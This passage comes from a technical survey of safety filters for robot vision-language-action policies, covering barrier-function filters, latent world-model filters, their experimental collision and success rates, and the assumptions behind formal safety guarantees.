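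Songqiao Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to such perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover, rather than to the control method.

### Reading the target from the policy's attention

AEGIS uses a large vision-language model to name the obstacle. This is slow, so AEGIS does it once per episode, and its ellipsoid becomes outdated if the obstacle moves. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a faster signal inside the VLA. The VLA has many *attention heads*, which weight each patch of the image when it computes an action, and a few concentrate their weight on the object the robot is about to approach.

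The KNOWS filter identifies the target object using one attention head in π0.5, chosen from all the heads because it attended most to the correct object over four recorded episodes. The filter adds up this head's attention to each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects do not score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly highest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter, including object tracking and the quadratic program, takes 49.3 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

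Seongbin Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a filter that knew the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. Averaged over the four suites, the results were:

| | Collisions, static obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe successes, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 76% | 21% |
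| Fixed starting position | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% | 56% |

A safe success is a completed task without a collision. The filter with a fixed obstacle position was nearly useless once the obstacle moved, while KNOWS worked equally well on static and moving obstacles. On static obstacles, though, a filter given the exact position did somewhat better than KNOWS.

KNOWS needs access to the VLA's internal calculations, so it cannot be used with a model that a company offers only through an API. More seriously, the filter exempts whatever the policy is heading for, so it may stop protecting an object that the policy reaches for by mistake. The attention signal also tends to be weaker when the policy is going wrong. In 80 episodes on the long tasks, early attention to the correct object was higher in a random successful episode than in a random failed one 89% of the time.

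The filter also uses a simplified barrier that does not strictly certify that the ellipsoids do not overlap. The researchers call it a practical safety margin and rely on the collision rates as evidence.

### Covering more of the arm

A robot's forearm can knock over a glass that its gripper avoids. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one inequality to the quadratic program, which still takes only about 2 milliseconds to solve. The filter follows a moving hazard by tracking points on it in the camera image every five control steps.

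The same gripper command can move the elbow and forearm in different ways, because the simulated arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to position and orient its gripper. To calculate the forearm's movement, the filter assumes the smallest joint speeds that produce the commanded movement, but the arm's own controller may use others. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids.

In simulation, the researchers tested six conditions, one with a still hazard and five with a hazard moving at 5 cm/s, using 624 episodes for each:

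| | Collisions | Tasks completed | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The reduction in collisions compared with AEGIS was statistically significant, but the increase in safe successes was not. In a fairer test of the extra ellipsoids, which used static obstacles and kept the perception and controller the same, collisions fell from 31.3% with only the gripper covered to 25.2% with the wrist and forearm also covered. On a real arm, Agarwal and Raghunathan recorded contact in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time. The robot completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without.

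The study also tested the filter with misplaced obstacles. When the ellipsoid was shifted by 2.5 cm, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions, and when it was shifted by 5 cm, the filter kept 73%. The 5 cm error from the worked example therefore makes the filter considerably less effective but still useful, partly because a shift in a random direction does not always bring the obstacle closer. The camera system's median error was 2.1 cm.

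Even when the filter had the exact shape and position of static obstacles, the collision rate was 21.9% with only the gripper covered and 14.4% with all five ellipsoids, so perception errors explain only part of the gap between the AEGIS theorem and its results. Some of the rest comes from the benchmark's definition of a collision, which includes any displacement of the obstacle by more than 1 mm. In the six-condition test, the robot itself had touched the hazard in only about half of the filtered episodes that counted as collisions.

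The inequality also does not include the hazard's speed. If the hazard approaches at 5 cm/s and the decay rate is 10 per second, the inequality doesn't require the arm to retreat at that speed until the ellipsoids overlap by 5 mm. The hazard can move another 1.25 cm between position updates. These distances are small, but they grow in proportion to the hazard's speed, and a person's hand can move much faster than 5 cm/s.

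Sometimes no command satisfies all the inequalities. The multi-link filter then executes the VLA's original action, which leaves the arm unprotected. KNOWS stops the arm instead. Stopping is usually better, though it does not help if the hazard keeps moving toward the arm.

### Correcting an action or steering its generation

A layer that corrects one action at a time can leave the robot stuck. If the VLA moves the gripper straight toward an obstacle, the layer slows the gripper until it hovers just in front, and nothing steers it around the side. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong et al., 2026) keeps the barrier as a hard constraint and adds a preference for commands that lead around the obstacle and back to the VLA's planned path. Safe successes on SafeLIBERO rose from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%, a difference of 8 episodes out of 320 that could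 easily be due to chance.

Other methods intervene while a flow-matching VLA is still denoising its action chunk. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, check the chunk after each of ten denoising steps. They add up its velocity commands to predict the gripper's next ten positions and require

$$B_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}, \qquad j=1,\dots,10,$$

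where $B_j$ is the clearance at position $j$ minus a margin of 1 cm. This is the barrier inequality for separate time steps. The worked example, with 20 checks a second, corresponds to $\gamma=0.1$, while the researchers use 0.9, which allows a much faster approach. If a predicted position breaks the rule, the computer finds the smallest change to the chunk that repairs it. The network then continues denoising from the corrected chunk, so it can adapt the rest of the movement, and the robot can begin to turn several actions before it reaches the obstacle.

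On SafeLIBERO, this method collided in 17.2% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with published figures of 22.1% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On the long tasks, success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. However, English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS estimated them from images. This advantage could explain the entire difference in collisions. The large gain on long tasks is harder to explain this way, and it fits the idea that the network works better when corrections are made during generation.

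Sinaei, Wu and Ebeigbe (2026), in *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, also put barriers inside the denoising process, and tested them on a real arm. They combined the constraints for all the actions in a chunk into one smooth barrier, and used a flat plane and a sphere as forbidden regions. In a set of more than 150 trials, the results were:

| | Trials without a violation | Tasks completed |
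|---|---|---|
| π0 without a filter | 15% | 75% |
| Baseline barrier filter | 68% | 68% |
| Barrier inside flow matching | 100% | 77% |

The baseline's low score is surprising, because a barrier filter with an exact model should never let the arm cross a known plane. The arm may not have followed its commands exactly, or the baseline may have been poorly tuned. The result is therefore stronger evidence about these two implementations than about the two approaches in general.

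The barrier keeps its formal guarantee in full only if it corrects the finished action just before the robot executes it, because forward invariance depends on the command the motors receive and the robot's state at that moment. A half-denoised chunk is not a physical movement, so satisfying the inequality on it guarantees nothing by itself. Sinaei and colleagues prove forward invariance in denoising time, meaning that the chunk stays within the constraints while the network refines it. The finished chunk can then be safe as a plan, but the proof does not cover what happens while the robot carries it out.

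The method of English and colleagues makes its last correction after the final denoising step, so the finished chunk of ten actions satisfies the constraints along the predicted path. The robot then executes the whole chunk without another check. If the arm deviates from the prediction or the obstacle moves, the guarantee no longer applies. An engineer could get the benefits of both approaches by steering the generation and then filtering each action against the latest measurements.

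*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Generation with Execution* (2026) argues that correcting noisy trajectories at every denoising step is slow and pushes the network away from its training data. It instead aligns the generation process with the robot's actual movement. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2026), which plans paths rather than running a VLA, applies the barrier only in a second phase, after the network has finished a path.

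*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shortens any denoising step that would take the chunk outside its permitted limits. It does this during training as well as at inference, so the network learns to work within the limits. If the starting noise is within the limits, the finished chunk must be too. All the actions in the paper's tests satisfied the limits. With limits on position, π0.5 succeeded in 80.3% of trials, compared with 75.3% for the unconstrained model.

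This guarantee requires the permitted set to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays within the set. Limits on speed or workspace size give convex sets, but the free space around a bottle is not convex, because a straight line from one side of the bottle to the other passes through it. The method is therefore better suited to enforcing a robot's fixed limits than to avoiding objects that the robot could pass on either side.

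### How the policy reacts to being corrected

Every correction moves the robot away from where the VLA's action would have taken it. If demonstrators always reached straight for a sponge, the training data has no examples of reaching it from 20 cm above, so the VLA may fail after the filter has lifted the arm over a box. Songqiao Hu and colleagues saw this with AEGIS. The robot avoided the obstacle, ended up higher than in most of the training data, and then behaved erratically. This is the compounding error of imitation learning, except that the safety layer causes the first deviation.

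In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on a real arm and tried to repair it with better demonstrations, a method they call InteR-VLA. In every trial, the arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with an AEGIS-style filter.

Each VLA learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task plus 150 others. In the "normal" set, these were also ordinary demonstrations. In the "diverse" set, people completed the task along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way. In the "avoidance" set, they moved over or around an obstacle that blocked the path. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the robot completed the task:

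| | Normal, no filter | Normal, filter | Diverse, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every trial without the filter, even when it completed the task, and in none of the 240 trials with it. But the filter reduced π0.5's success to 5% on both tasks when the model had learned only from normal demonstrations. The same kind of filter had raised average success on SafeLIBERO. The results probably differ because collisions on SafeLIBERO often ruined the task, whereas in these experiments the robot could bump into the obstacle and carry on.

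More varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance and often improved on the unfiltered policy. All the sets were the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 completed the sponge task safely in 50–60% of trials using the varied sets, compared with 5% using the normal one. The diverse set is especially useful in practice because it can be collected without knowing where the obstacles will be.

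Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple inequality. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the varied ones, and $p_S$ the distribution that the robot meets when the filter is active. If a fraction $\beta$ of the data is varied, the combined data set $p'$ satisfies

$$TV(p',p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,TV(p_0,p_S) + \beta\,TV(p_\nu,p_S),$$

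where $TV$ measures the total difference between two distributions. Adding varied demonstrations therefore helps coverage whenever they resemble the filtered robot's experience more closely than ordinary ones do. The researchers could not check this condition directly, because $p_S$ is unknown when people record the demonstrations. The proof also treats $p_S$ as fixed, although retraining the policy changes where the filtered robot goes.

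Some of the benefit transferred between tasks. When π0.5 was trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 normal ones with the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% after only normal demonstrations. The varied sets also kept their advantage with obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types and positions.

π0.5 still needed the filter after training on better demonstrations. Without the filter, it avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of trials after diverse training and in 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

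## Safety filters that learn their model from camera images

A barrier filter needs a formula for how close the robot is to failure. For a collision, that formula is a distance. Nobody has a formula for how close a bag of sweets is to spilling, because it would have to describe how the bag folds, how the sweets slide and where the gripper is holding the plastic. But anyone can see in a photograph whether sweets have spilled. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) relied on such visible evidence to build a *latent safety filter*, which learns both the dynamics and the definition of failure from camera images.

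### Building the filter

The engineer first records images and actions from the robot and trains a *world model* on them. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, $z$. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Training only requires that the numbers in $z$ help reconstruct or predict what the camera sees, so no one chooses what each number stands for.

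People then label recorded images as safe or failed, and the engineer trains a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. It takes the place of the margin function in the worst-case game. The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened, such as sweets lying on the table, so the filter also needs the safety Bellman equation to find the states from which a spill is no longer avoidable:

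$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $z'$ is the next latent state according to the world model, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes the training converge. The latent state contains far too many numbers (544 in one experiment) for the equation to be solved on a grid, so reinforcement learning solves it approximately. Training uses sequences generated by the world model, which researchers call *imagination*, so the robot does not have to cause more spills while it learns to avoid them. In the simplest experiment, each imagined sequence started from a recorded image and stopped after 25 steps, since longer predictions drift from the data.

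This equation averages over the world model's predictions and has no adversary, unlike the worst-case game. It therefore makes no allowance for the real world behaving worse than the model predicts.

While the robot runs, the filter encodes the current image and predicts the latent state that the task policy's action would lead to. If that state's learned safety value is below a threshold, the filter switches to the action with the highest safety value. In theory the threshold would be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors and delays.

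### A car, some blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a problem that can be solved exactly on a grid, so they could check its answers. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s and has to steer around a circular obstacle. The filter received only images and the car's heading, but it judged which states were safe almost as well as a learned filter that received the true position. The image-based filter had an F1 score of 0.984 and the other 0.987, where F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives and a perfect classifier scores 1. In tests from 250 starting states in which safety was possible, the image-based filter's fallback kept the car safe in 240 and the other filter's fallback in 246.

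They then retrained the world model on data in which the car never turned right. The new filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error made the filter overly cautious, but gaps in the data can also make a filter classify unsafe states as safe.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to pick up a green block standing between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, a rule that a distance limit cannot express. In one recorded sequence, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would occur about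 7% of the time. With a competing method, which estimates the probability of failure, a block fell in 28% of runs. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22%, but the arm then failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

The last test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 random trajectories, 150 in which a person picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which the sweets spilled. To get a dangerous task policy, the researchers sealed the bag on the inside and demonstrated lifting it by the closed end. With an unsealed bag and no filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a better policy, trained to hold the bag by the middle, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

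The same filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the pretrained image network recognised the new bags as similar to the old one, but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

This matches a limit that they state. Even if the equation were solved perfectly, any assurance would be limited to the recordings and labels used to train the world model and the classifier. The solution they could compute has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may each contain errors. The data also need to include failures, so teaching a robot not to drop glasses, for example, requires recordings of it dropping some.

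### Dangers the camera does not show

Some hazards don't appear in the camera images. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained on colour and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one trained on colour images alone failed in 85% of trials.

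An ordinary accuracy score can hide this problem. A simple classifier correctly labelled 87% of cases as overheated or safe from colour images, compared with 97% from infrared. But most cases were safe, and when the overheated and safe cases were weighted equally, accuracy from colour images was 63%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much an image reduces uncertainty about safety. They estimated a reduction of 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared.

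In other cases the camera shows a failure clearly, but only after it has happened. The same researchers had a robot tip an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, the model made this mistake for only one chunk.

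The robot can also run with only a colour camera. For the wax task, infrared images helped shape the latent state during training. For the rice task, the filter's threshold was adjusted to match how well the world model predicted spills. Both changes made the robot safer and more cautious.

When the hazard is geometric, a filter that uses a distance sensor tends to work better than one that uses only a camera. In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained filters to stop a humanoid robot from walking into bins. In simulation, the robot collided in 49% of runs without a filter, 30% with a camera-based filter, 20% with one based on LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) and 18% with one that used both sensors. Using a world model to look one step ahead changed these rates by at most three percentage points. On the real robot, before any retraining on real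 data, the robot collided in 8 of 10 trials with the camera-based filter and 2 of 10 with the filter that used both sensors.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model predicts an outcome for any action, even one unlike anything in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on data in which a car never entered a certain forbidden zone. When the model simulated the car driving into the zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions would not stop the car.

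Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree, $u$. On familiar transitions the networks have learned from the same examples and should agree, but on unfamiliar ones they may not. The filter then treats strong disagreement as a failure in its own right, by replacing the classifier with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

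where $\epsilon$ is the highest permitted disagreement and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. The Bellman equation then also steers the robot away from states that lead to unreliable predictions. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions:

| | Failures | Safe successes | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
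|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement measure | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter prevented about twice as many failures as the old one but overrode the policy five times as often. It also reduced failures on a real arm playing Jenga, in replays of 50 sequences that had toppled the tower.

They set $\epsilon$ by *conformal prediction*, a method that uses held-out examples to pick a threshold that a new example of the same kind will rarely exceed. This guarantees a limit on false alarms, in which the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but not on how often the filter misses a wrong prediction.

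Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so they can agree even when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a normal floor and then drove a simulated car over a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low everywhere, and the existing filters failed to keep the car from hitting an obstacle.

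Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next camera image. The distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the image is the error, and recent errors determine a radius $q$. The filter then uses the lowest safety value within that radius of its next prediction $\hat z$:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q} V(z).$$

On the slippery patch, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered away in time. The method must observe some errors before it can respond, so it starts each run with the largest radius it allows.

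Its theorem limits the share of time steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With target rates of 10% and 5% in the two stages of calibration, and an adaptation rate of 0.05, the limit over 200 steps is about 25%. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, so it would not apply on a slippery floor if all the calibration runs took place on a dry one. It covers only the prediction error in the latent state, so the robot could still fail while that error stays within the radius.

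### Constraints given as a picture or a sentence

Each of these filters protects against the failures it was trained on, so a new rule normally requires training a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the rule with an image of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets in one corner of a table. The filter compares the latent states of this image and the current scene, and counts the scene as a failure if the two are too similar. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one.

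In the car test, the general filter did about as well as one trained on a single obstacle, with fallbacks that stayed safe from 92.4% and 90.8% of starting states respectively. Similarity in the original latent space was a poor guide to danger, and the general filter's figure fell to 83.6% when Agrawal and colleagues left out a small network trained to measure similarity in position. On a real arm sweeping objects across a table, fewer than 2% of the measured distances to the forbidden region were below the permitted minimum. The method assumes that the forbidden image resembles one from the world model's training data.

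Describing what the robot should avoid in a sentence is more convenient than showing it in a photograph, but the results so far are weaker. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a filter directly in a simulator, without a world model. The filter uses the internal representation of π0.5, which combines camera images with an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". In a task where the arm had to move a block past obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the arm wiped 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. A version that received the exact object positions also collided in 46% of runs on the block task, so perception was not the only difficulty.

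The filter responded to the wording of the instruction. When the task policy headed for an object named in the instruction, the arm touched it in 26% of runs, compared with 74% when the instruction did not mention the object. For objects absent from training, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 48 percentage points to 8.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could replace people in labeling the failures. They showed eleven models 250 images of failures and 250 of safe scenes. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures, and several others classified nearly everything as safe. The researchers therefore trained their filter on distances from the simulator.

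### Safe actions lost in the encoding

The encoder can also make a filter needlessly cautious. If it gives nearly the same latent state to a scene where an action is safe and one where the same action is dangerous, the filter can't block the action in the dangerous scene without also blocking it in the safe one. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this by sorting recorded actions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions in cells that also contain at least one unsafe action.

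Suppose the records contain 100 safe actions, and 40 of them lie in cells that also contain an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of those cells to avoid accepting a recorded unsafe action, so it refuses at least 40 safe actions regardless of the rest of its design. Mootz and colleagues prove in general that the overlap, meaning the share of safe actions in cells that also contain an unsafe one, is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

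They compared three ways of using safety labels in a task where a ball rolls through a maze with a block in a random place. They could train a classifier on top of a finished world model, include the labels in the world model's own training, or train a separate encoder on the labels alone. In each case they set the filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of unsafe actions:

| | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
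|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of its runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, wall contacts fell to 6% and block contacts to 1%. The other filters kept wall contacts to at most 1%, largely because they often stopped the ball altogether.

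The overlap depends on how finely the engineer divides the cells, so it is useful for comparing encoders but means little as an absolute number. The filters in the table use trained classifiers whose output can vary within a cell, so they block fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder left almost all information about it out of the latent state. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter built on the world model classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

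A filter can meet its guarantee on average and still have a serious weakness. The filter on the world model accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, within its 2% limit, but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. Most hazards in the data came from the walls, which never moved, so caution near the walls was enough to meet the limit. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, so the ranking may differ on other tasks.

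### Recognising danger and choosing a safe action

A vision-language-action model that starts from random noise can propose several action chunks for the same scene. A filter could predict the outcome of each and let the robot execute a safe one, which would keep its movements close to what the policy learned. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) asked how good a world model has to be for this to work, starting with the best possible one, an exact copy of the robot's simulator.

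The filter first simulates the action chunk that the policy would have executed. If that chunk breaks a rule, the filter simulates 15 others and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short fallback motions. One lifts the gripper by about 2 cm, and the other lifts it while moving away from the nearest non-target object. The rules forbid moving a non-target object by more than 5 mm, pressing with more than 200 newtons, tilting a carried object too far, and hitting the arm against itself.

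With the exact simulator, the filter raised the share of episodes without a violation by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. This range covers three policies on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and only π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered scenes. On LIBERO-10, one of the task suites, the share for π0.5 rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. Task success fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

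Bolla then replaced the simulator with learned critics, networks that estimate the probability that a chunk will break a rule. He trained six of them on simulated outcomes from 46,202 decisions. Five received both the scene and the proposed chunk, but none of them outperformed the sixth, which received only the scene. He measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe chunk gets a higher danger score than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. The sixth critic scored 0.864, and the other five scored between 0.778 and 0.864.

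A critic can have a high AUROC on chunks pooled from different scenes and still be unable to pick out the safe chunks within a scene. Suppose 15 of 16 chunks are unsafe in one scene and 1 of 16 in another. A critic that gives every chunk in the first scene the same high danger score, and every chunk in the second the same low one, has an AUROC of 0.94 over all 32 chunks, but it can't identify the one safe chunk in the first scene.

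Within a single scene, the five critics that received the chunk had an AUROC of only 0.551 to 0.560. When the policy's own chunk was unsafe and a safe one was available, the best critic picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. A latent world model of the type used in the Skittles experiment scored 0.46 and 0.45 on the two suites. A video model predicted the final positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, worse than the 5.8 mm from assuming they would not move.

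These results do not directly test a latent safety filter, because the filter does not choose among the policy's chunks. But its fallback also depends on ranking actions, since it must find the one with the highest learned value in the current state. That may be easier, because holding a bag steady differs more from yanking it than two chunks from the same policy usually differ from each other.

#### Millimetres and fallbacks

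Even an exact simulator is of limited use if the robot does not know exactly where objects are. Bolla shifted the simulated objects by small random amounts before each prediction. On the LIBERO-Spatial suite, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain. Part of this loss came from the 5 mm rule, since an object that already seems to have moved too far cannot trigger a new warning. Without this effect, the loss was 39%. The losses on LIBERO-10 were smaller, at 34% with the effect and 21% without it, though the 34% loss could be due to chance.

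Again, the simulator was better at recognising unsafe chunks than at choosing safe alternatives. At a median error of 2.35 mm, it still identified unsafe chunks with an AUROC of 0.95, but it picked a safe alternative in 61% of cases, down from 100%.

Real perception reduces the filter's safety gain more than these median errors suggest, in large part because it occasionally makes large errors. Bolla trained a network to estimate object positions from images. For non-target objects, its median error was 0.56 mm, but one estimate in ten was off by more than 3.4 mm. With this network, the filter kept 6.5 points less of its safety gain than with random errors of about the same median. The multi-link filter of Agarwal and Raghunathan could largely tolerate errors of a few centimetres, because it only has to keep the arm at a distance, not predict whether an object will move by 5 mm.

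When the policy's own chunk was unsafe, none of 64 sampled chunks was safe in 43% of cases on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10. Drawing more samples helps little, because they all come from a policy that is already heading toward an unsafe state. In 106 cases where all 16 chunks were unsafe, drawing new ones produced a safe option 6% of the time, compared with 66% when the arm was held still first.

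The fallback motions turned out to matter more than the choice among chunks. Bolla ran each part of the filter separately with π0.5, which gave these gains in the share of safe episodes, in percentage points:

| | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Choice among chunks only | 5.7 | 14.0 |
| Fallback motions only | 10.7 | 20.0 |

The fallback-only filter simulates the policy's chunk and at most two simple motions. It was nearly as safe as the full filter, but task success on LIBERO-10 fell by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter. An engineer may therefore gain more from a good fallback than from a model that can rank many similar chunks. The fallback-only filter still relied on the exact simulator to decide when to act and which motion to use, and Bolla did not test it with the other policies.

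The poor results for learned critics may partly reflect their training data. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) included both safe and unsafe chunks, and a critic can learn to rank only from those. All of them came from one policy. When Bolla retrained critics with more of these decisions, their ranking improved slightly, but they did not pick safe chunks measurably more often. Some findings about position errors rest on even fewer cases, and one measurement on LIBERO-Spatial used only 18 decisions.

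All the experiments were run in simulation, and the filter is too slow for a real robot. The robot executes a quarter of a second of movement before each new decision. On an eight-processor machine, checking a safe chunk of actions took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, and finding an alternative to an unsafe one took 5 to 8 seconds on average.

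## What a closed-loop safety guarantee claims and assumes

Filters that learn from camera images only make failures rarer, while a strict guarantee rules them out in every case of a stated kind. Writing those cases out in full makes the guarantee easier to judge.

### A guarantee written out

Let $x_t$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings, $a_t$ the action that the learned policy proposes, and $d_t$ the disturbance, which includes whatever nearby people do. The filter $\phi$ turns the proposal into the command that the motors receive, so the next state is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\phi(x_t,a_t),d_t)$. The guarantee is

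$$\forall x_0\in S,\;\; \forall d_0,d_1,\dots\in D,\;\; \forall a_0,a_1,\dots\in A,\;\; \forall t\ge 0:\quad x_t\notin F,$$

where ∀ means "for every". From every starting state in the set $S$, under every sequence of disturbances within the bound $D$, and for every sequence of actions that the policy may propose, the robot never enters the failure set $F$.

For the corridor robot, $F$ is contact with a person while the robot is moving, and $D$ allows the person to walk at up to 1.6 m/s. When the robot is moving at 2 m/s, $S$ contains gaps of 1.66 m or more. $A$ contains every command the policy can output.

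The proof is by induction. Suppose $S$ contains no failures and the robot is in $S$. The robot executes the policy's proposed action if the filter finds that it would keep the next state in $S$ under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, the robot executes the fallback, which keeps the state in $S$ by assumption. Either way, the robot is still in $S$, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chose its action, so the policy could be a VLA, a person or a random number generator.

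Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that safety in this sense is a property of the whole closed loop. Whether $S$ exists, and how large it is, depends on the controller and on what the motors and brakes can do. The corridor robot is safe with a 2 m gap on a dry floor but not on a wet one.

### Weaker kinds of guarantee

Most safety claims about robots are weaker than this one.

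| Kind | What it claims | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | No failure under any disturbance in $D$ | The model and its bounds |
| Probabilistic | The chance of failure in a given period is at most, say, 0.1% | An assumed distribution of disturbances |
| Statistical | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below some figure | Trials that are a fair sample of later use |
| Empirical | So many failures in so many trials | Only the trials themselves |

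Huang and colleagues observed no collisions in 240 filtered trials on a real arm, which is an empirical result. They chose the tasks and obstacles, so the trials were not a random sample of how people will use the arm. The same result from a random sample would also support a statistical claim, that the collision rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

A low failure rate can also hide a group of cases in which the robot always fails. A robot that hits one person in a thousand might do so at random, or it might hit every person on crutches. A worst-case guarantee rules out both if $D$ covers how people on crutches move.

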